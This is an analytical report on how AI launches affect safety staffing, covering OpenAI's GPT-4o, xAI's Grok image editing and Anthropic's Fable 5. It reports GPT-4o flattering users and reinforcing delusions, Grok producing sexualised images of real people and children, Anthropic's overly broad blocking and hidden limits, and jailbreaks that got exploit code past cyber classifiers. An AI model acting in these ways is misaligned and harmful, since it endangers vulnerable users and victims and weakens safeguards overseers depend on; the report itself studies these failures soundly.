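The FBI accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations, the first of which was to base its staffing plans on realistic estimates of need. In its written reply to the Inspector General's office, it conceded that it could not keep staffing some missions at the expense of others and forecast that it would need 38% more agents by 2011.

The FBI disputed the finding that it had neglected public corruption, its top criminal priority. It pointed out that it had used only 36 fewer agents on corruption in 2004 than in 2000 and had obtained 102 more convictions. The objection is reasonable, since a small fall in staff need not reduce results. The FBI also reported that it had restored health care fraud staffing almost to its funded level in 2005, with 403 agents against 407 funded posts.

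There is a good argument that the transfer was right despite the gaps. The attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people. Before them, the FBI had listed counterterrorism among its top priorities while assigning most of its agents to ordinary crime. Missing one terrorism lead could plausibly do more harm than leaving thousands of small bank frauds uninvestigated, and the FBI kept most of its agents on the larger ones. Its terrorism referrals to prosecutors rose from 150 to 1,198, though referrals don't measure how many attacks it prevented. UPI's *Anti-terror diverts FBI from other crimes* (2004) reports that the 2004 audit did not criticise the shift. A year later, the auditors agreed that the FBI had to address the worst crimes first.

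This argument may well justify moving 2,190 agents. But the FBI had planned to move about half that number, so managers had less reason to decide which crimes would go without investigators, or to warn the agencies that might have taken on those cases. Shukovsky, Johnson and Lathrop (2007) reported in the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that five and a half years after the attacks, the government had still not replaced at least 2,400 transferred agents. Two attorneys general in a row had turned down the FBI's requests for more agents.

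### What carries over to an AI company

A company's planned transfers can understate the real ones for much the same reasons. If managers formally lend ten reviewers to a launch, other staff may also spend a day or two a week on it without changing jobs, and managers may fill vacancies on the launch team before those in fraud. This can happen whenever there is one task that managers won't leave short-staffed, and a fixed release date can easily make the launch that task.

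The FBI has more recently moved agents to immigration work. Niskanen Center's *The impact of reassigning 6700 federal workers to immigration* puts the FBI's required contribution at about 6.6% of its workforce, and adds that field offices have reportedly told agents to spend up to a third of their time on such work. A count of formal reassignments would miss the time diverted by field offices. The 2005 auditors could measure this kind of shift because FBI agents record their hours by type of case, but nobody has published a comparable audit of an AI company.

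Substitution applies less well to an AI company, which has no local police force to take over its cases. A bank might stop a payment to a scammer who uses a chatbot, and a social network might remove the scammer's posts, but neither can read the scammer's conversations with the chatbot or close the chatbot account. For that work, most abuse categories at an AI company are closer to small bank frauds than to drug cases.

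A company has an advantage over the FBI because its classifiers keep running when staff move. A launch also lasts weeks rather than years, so the company can return people to the older work before it loses their knowledge of it, unless it moves them to the next launch first.

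## OpenAI's GPT-4o: a fast launch and the late attention to users in distress

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's default model. Employees soon complained that the company had rushed its safety tests. About a year later, journalists and families began to describe users who had become delusional or suicidal during long conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI's investigators had not been looking for such users. There is good evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests and that it neglected users in distress, but much less evidence that the launch caused this neglect by pulling staff away.

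### A week of tests before release

The rushed tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal also ran, that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a release date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," an anonymous source told the Post. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) put the testing time at nine days, also citing unnamed sources. Both figures may well describe the same testing, counted differently.

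OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the week had been enough to complete the tests, even if the timing was "squeezed". The team had anticipated the problem in April, so it had run rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. Afterwards, the team member said, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

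That week was also only part of the testing. Outside red-teamers had worked on GPT-4o for months, and OpenAI's system card for the model lists self-harm among the subjects they covered. The tests that leaders compressed were for catastrophic risks, and a full month of them would probably not have revealed how the model treats a lonely teenager over several thousand messages.

The Post described the preparedness team as separate from an older division that dealt with concrete harms such as racial bias and misinformation, so the most rushed staff were probably not the ones who handled everyday abuse. Fortune (2024) reported more generally that pressure to release GPT-4o, and then o1 in September, made it hard for OpenAI's research and safety teams to keep pace. No other reporting on GPT-4o comes closer to showing that the launch displaced existing work, but Fortune didn't identify any work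 that staff dropped.

Testing time seems to have stayed short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's eight sources also described less thorough testing and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Shorter tests aren't always worse, since software can now run many evaluations quickly. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't "very fair" to describe them as reduced, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

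### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o far more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also made the model more likely to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

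A week later, OpenAI published a frank post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately.

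Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of its usefulness and personality, ran safety evaluations, had staff test it by hand and gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

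According to OpenAI's post-mortem, some hands-on testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the sycophancy. It is hard to see how both accounts can be completely right. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers overruled a much clearer warning than the company admitted in its post-mortem.

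OpenAI says it released the update because the people in the A/B test liked it. Four employees told the New York Times that those people were also more likely to come back every day. The company now calls the decision "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. That version was also too flattering, according to chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

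More staff might not have prevented this, since the testers were available and gave their opinion, but managers gave more weight to the numbers. The missing sycophancy test is slightly more likely to have resulted from moving staff, because launches need the same people who can build such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on one had already started and that OpenAI decided to speed it up after the update failed. Anthropic had built its own in 2022. Launches may have repeatedly delayed OpenAI's test, or the company may not have thought it urgent. Nothing OpenAI has published about the update shows which explanation is right.

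### What OpenAI's monitoring looked for

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters wrote that OpenAI had not seen the scale of the problem because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

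OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that summer, is mostly consistent with this account. The only human review it mentions is for users who seem to be planning to hurt somebody else. A small team read those conversations and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, go to the police. OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Privacy may also help explain why it had no comparable team for self-harm, in which case the gap was partly deliberate.

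OpenAI did have some protections for suicidal users, however. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and point people to crisis lines, and classifiers blocked some of the answers that broke these rules. But OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the model's safety training could weaken over a long conversation. The second weakness is serious because the users in most trouble may be talking to the chatbot for hours a day.

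OpenAI acknowledged that its first protections focused on acute self-harm. ChatGPT had very little protection for users in other kinds of distress. If a user said after two sleepless nights that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat it as play and encourage them.

OpenAI's tests had the same gap. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model that replaced GPT-4o, scoring each by the share of its answers to difficult prompts that broke no policy.

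| Subject of the test | Existed at the August launch | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | Yes | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | Yes | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | No | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August model did worst on the two subjects that OpenAI had not been testing. Its scores are low partly because the company builds these tests from cases that its current models handle badly, so they are a poor measure of ordinary conversations. Still, an improvement from 27% to 93% in seven weeks suggests that the problem had persisted more for lack of attention than for lack of a technical breakthrough. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work.

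OpenAI introduced human review for self-harm that autumn. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how trained reviewers check possible signs of serious self-harm by teenagers, after which the company may alert the parents. By November, OpenAI was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide.

### How many users showed signs of distress

In late October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Hill and Valentino-DeVries give.

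| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Staff produced these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians review the definitions, and analysing a sample of real conversations. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

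Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 700 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will wrongly flag about 1,000 people, more than the number of real cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it gave no error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates. The detector will also miss people who hide how they feel. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially and that later ones might not be comparable.

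Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers people who are vulnerable, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs in a particular week, so both figures could be right.

The estimates also don't show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal for other reasons. Because OpenAI published nothing similar for 2023 or 2024, outsiders can't tell whether the share of users in distress rose after GPT-4o came out. Facebook's figures for 2020 were crude, but they included an earlier period for comparison.

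### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The lawyers allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk.

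If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI had a working detector, at least for text, but no one assigned to review its results. The lawyers present the scores as records the company made in real time. If the lawyers instead got the scores by running his messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected rather than what it did detect.

The family blames the launch. Its lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that Altman brought GPT-4o forward from later in the year to beat a Google event by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. They also argue that OpenAI tested the model with single questions, where it scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions, and that it scored only 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the later test was full of cases chosen for their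 difficulty. But OpenAI accepts that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, which supports the family's criticism of testing with single questions.

In their other main allegation, the lawyers say OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced guidelines that told the model to refuse self-harm content with an instruction to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took self-harm off a list of disallowed content, although the new text still barred the model from encouraging it. OpenAI says it had been training models to respond supportively since early 2023, which would make the May 2024 wording less of a break than the family claims. Either way, OpenAI could have changed these rules without moving any staff.

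OpenAI denies causing the death. In a court filing that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The first state suit, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), followed on 1 June 2026. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI received a subpoena from several states later that month and promised to answer it "constructively". On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued under consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or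 others. They also allege that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests the product, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) has the fullest version of the statement. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended.

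The company also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is not very reassuring, because OpenAI had found in its own research that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, and Raine's parents allege that he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

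### Did the launch take anyone away from users in distress?

Nobody has named a person or team who left work on self-harm or distress for GPT-4o. The preparedness team had to hurry most, but testing new models for catastrophic risks was already its job. No figures compare coverage of distress before and after the launch, so there is no measured loss that a transfer could explain. Raine's conversations also took place four to eleven months after the release, when any borrowed staff could have returned, unless they had been moved to the next launch. Fortune's account of continuous pressure is consistent with a second move but doesn't show that one happened.

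OpenAI had no investigators looking for users in distress, so the GPT-4o launch could not have taken any away from that work. The company had a policy and some training for suicide, but almost nothing for delusions or emotional reliance, and nobody was searching conversations for either. On this evidence, the fact that OpenAI had never staffed this work explains the late attention to distress much better than a temporary move of staff to the launch does.

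OpenAI's own explanation suggests that it didn't see the risk coming. The post-mortem on the April update says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" and had been less common a year earlier. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began to pay attention in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

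This is believable about the scale but less so about the risk itself, because OpenAI employees had been discussing the risk for five years. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind some of the chatbot companions on the app Replika, and distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger is speaking with hindsight and tested a much older model, but the company took the problem seriously enough to argue about it at length, and it eventually stopped working with Replika.

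Outside testers of GPT-4o's new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. This led OpenAI to return to the subject and begin its first study of users' emotional well-being, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024 they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference to mental and social outcomes, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. This additional research is the only documented effect of the launch on this category.

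OpenAI therefore had warnings from its own staff and, by early 2025, its own study, but still had nobody searching for users in distress. A looser form of displacement could explain this, in which each launch absorbs the new hires and the engineers who build tests, so a known risk may never get a team. Internal planning records could show this, for example a request for staff that managers turned down because of a release, but none has become public. The distinction affects the remedy, because returning every borrowed employee to their old job the day after GPT-4o came out would still have left nobody assigned to read Adam Raine's messages.

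## xAI's Grok image editing: a launch with few safety staff to begin with

OpenAI had investigators when it released GPT-4o, though none of them looked for users in distress. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. At the end of that year, xAI gave users of the social network X a photo-editing tool, which they used to digitally undress real women and children. xAI probably had too few safety staff to move any of them to a launch.

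### The release

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and at the time it also owned X. Grok has a public account there. Users could ask it to alter somebody's photo, and the account posted the result for everyone to see.

Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the editing feature to 29 December 2025. The day before, Grok had already produced an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). News reports quoted an apology from Grok, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and xAI itself had not commented as of 2 January.

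The problem was months old by then. A person who worked with the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026).

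### How many of the images were sexualised

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, each estimated the total. The hourly rates for their estimates are simple averages. Bloomberg reported a researcher's one-day analysis of Grok's account, which *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* also describes.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Sexualised images | Per hour |
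|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 Dec–8 Jan | AI models classified 525,000 images from 1–7 January, and people checked a selection | 1.8 million, women only (41% of all images) | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 | 3.0 million (65%) | 11,400 |
| Researcher cited by Bloomberg | 24 hours | Analysis of Grok's account on X | About 144,000 in the day | 6,000 |

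The estimates are reasonably close, given that the Times counted only women and chose a conservative figure. CCDH also counted men and children, and it classed images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

Neither total is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its figure mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Some people also asked for sexualised pictures of themselves. But both totals leave out whatever users made privately on Grok's app and website.

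CCDH based its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. Some may not meet the legal definition, because a picture of a child in swimwear could count as sexualised in CCDH's analysis, but it would be a very serious failure even if only a small fraction did.

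### Who worked on safety, and who left

xAI's team of two or three people was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The xAI figure comes from two unnamed people and doesn't include X's own safety teams and moderators, who also dealt with abuse.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Their filters were also poorly suited to the new images, because X mostly relied on hash-matching to find child abuse material, and a newly edited photo has no match. In the coverage formula, $d$ would be close to zero for these images, so extra reviewers would have had very little to review.

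A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI. Three of them announced in early December, a few weeks before the surge, that they were leaving. Devin Kim, an engineer, had already gone. He alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* reports that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026.

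Former employees say management saw safeguards as an obstacle. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Before the scandal, Musk had reportedly told staff he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator (Intelligibberish, *When AI Safety Teams Quit*).

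Most of these people spoke anonymously, and Kim has a financial interest in his case, but their accounts fit what Siddiqui and colleagues found in documents and interviews. Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, and staff were training Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

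Musk rejected former employees' criticism that he had dismantled the safety department, replying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). This could work if product teams had the time and authority to delay a release, but the reorganisation he announced that month doesn't suggest that they did. It divided xAI into four product areas, and he told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

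### xAI's account and the restrictions it added

Musk said in January that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed the bug whenever "adversarial hacking" of prompts got around those refusals. The first claim could be literally true, since CCDH counted sexualised images, most of which may not have shown nudity. The hacking explanation is harder to accept, because users were making plain requests in public and one employee estimated that Grok had been granting most of them since the spring.

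On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it said nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still allowed sexual content when Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January.

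xAI imposed the first restriction eight days after the surge began, without enlarging its safety team. Human reviewers could not have done the same job. Grok's account was posting nearly 490,000 images a day, and checking them all would have taken almost 500 people, even at 1,000 images each per day. xAI mainly lacked engineers to build a detector before the release and a manager willing to delay the feature until the detector worked. It also had commercial reasons not to delay. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

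In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician still accessible on Grok's website despite the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI, and in its stock market filing it put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million.

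The company has increasingly blamed its users. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reports that in July xAI sued a 67-year-old man, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children. In November, SpaceX said that people who made prohibited images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police (Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026)). Some users surely did work around the safeguards, but in the first days of January a one-line request was often enough to get such an image.

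### The investigations so far

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and dropped, for now, its separate duties to protect children from harmful but legal material. Ofcom has not said whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional notice and X can respond, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the UK's Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom extend this case to xAI, the company with the tiny safety team (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*).

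The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had done this before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

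French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a criminal inquiry that also covers the platform's algorithms. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Investigating judges took over in May, and the prosecutor has asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

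Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Their attorneys general argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Because the allegation is about a choice, a court could accept it whatever the size of the safety team.

### The EU ban on "nudification"

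Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the wording and the maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

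The EU ban covers general tools like Grok as well as apps built for undressing people. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection. This is close to a legally binding release gate, a test that a product must pass before launch. A company with three safety staff could still launch an image editor in Europe, but it would have to build the safeguards first.

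Many of the January images may fall outside the ban, because a picture of someone in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. The Commission's guidelines on the ban's limits are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

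### Did xAI move anyone?

There is no good evidence that xAI moved staff from abuse work to the image editor. The three senior leaders quit, and Kim says xAI fired him. The closest thing to a transfer was xAI telling labellers who had been skipping sexual material to start working with it. They were training the product before and after, so the change removed a safeguard without taking anyone off an abuse queue.

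One former employee linked Grok's turn to sexual content partly to the "dissolution" of the safety team, according to AIChief's *Unpacking xAI's mass exodus*, which summarises The Verge's reporting. This could point to a real transfer of staff. Dissolving the team would have permanently displaced safety work if xAI gave the members product jobs, but not if they simply left. It is unclear from the account which happened, and Musk disputes the criticism behind it.

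The abuse work that suffered here concerned sexualised images of real people, including children, a much clearer category than in the GPT-4o case. The figures count the images Grok made but don't give the share that xAI caught, reviewed or removed in time. xAI's earlier record gives no baseline either, except that it filed no child abuse reports with NCMEC for 2024 (Futurism's *Grok's Populi*).

The timing also makes it less likely that a transfer was the main cause. Grok was already fulfilling requests to undress people in the spring of 2025, before the December release and before the three leaders left. The release let everyone on X exploit an existing weakness. The leaders' departure may have slowed the response, but X's own safety teams had warned management without effect, so a fully staffed team at xAI might also have been overruled.

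### How a permanent shortage differs from a transfer

When staff are moved temporarily, coverage of existing abuse usually falls and then recovers, as Instagram's 2020 figures for suicide posts did. With a permanent shortage, coverage is already poor before the launch and does not recover afterward. Grok fits this second pattern, because the failures began months before the release and Wired was still finding the resulting images in June. But a company that had decided to allow such images would look much the same from outside, and xAI seems to have both lacked safety staff and chosen to allow the images.

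When a company lends out reviewers, the remaining staff are the first to notice a problem because they can see their queue growing. At xAI, users and the safety teams at X noticed the problem first, and those teams didn't know whom to tell.

In a very small team, it is also hard to separate the effects of having too few staff from the effects of moving staff to a launch. If one person in a team of three spends two weeks preparing a launch, the team loses a third of its capacity for existing work during that time, and nobody outside the company would notice.

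A company that moves safety staff to a launch can send them back, or it can prevent the move with a staffing floor, a minimum number of people who must stay on existing work. At xAI, a floor would have protected two or three people, so the company needed to hire. After the scandal, it advertised several safety roles, including one for an engineer to build detectors for abuse, spam and child safety violations. Recruiting and training people for these roles takes months, but xAI could have kept the image editor switched off from the start.

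## Anthropic in 2026: strong safeguards on the new model, weak ones on an older model

xAI had almost no safety staff to move. Anthropic had more, and it has publicly confirmed a transfer. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it moved people "from various teams" to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August, the news site TechCrunch found that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model still on sale, readily wrote sexual content that Anthropic bans. It is tempting to blame the second event on the first, but the dates mostly point the other way.

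### From restricted access to public release

Anthropic first offered a model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It limited access to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would have been valuable to criminals. Less than three months later, the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). On the same day, it gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

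Fable 5's main new protection was a set of classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude app, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The rate would have been much higher for a biologist, because the company diverted most biology and chemistry questions.

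Anthropic admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. It deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and this "safety margin" was larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material.

The cyber safeguards did well in testing. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about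 two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one.

The automated attacker also completed most of the tasks on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February without any classifiers to block cyber requests.

### Changes after the launch

Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with building large language models, such as designing chips for them, without telling users when the limit applied. Willison (2026) quoted the system card's passage on this in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the company dropped the hidden limit the day after the launch. By 11 June, the card described a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

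On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

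While investigating, Anthropic found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Opus 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5. It reasonably concluded that the bypass had given attackers nothing new. But this also means its older models could already do what the new classifier was meant to stop. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which also wrote the code.

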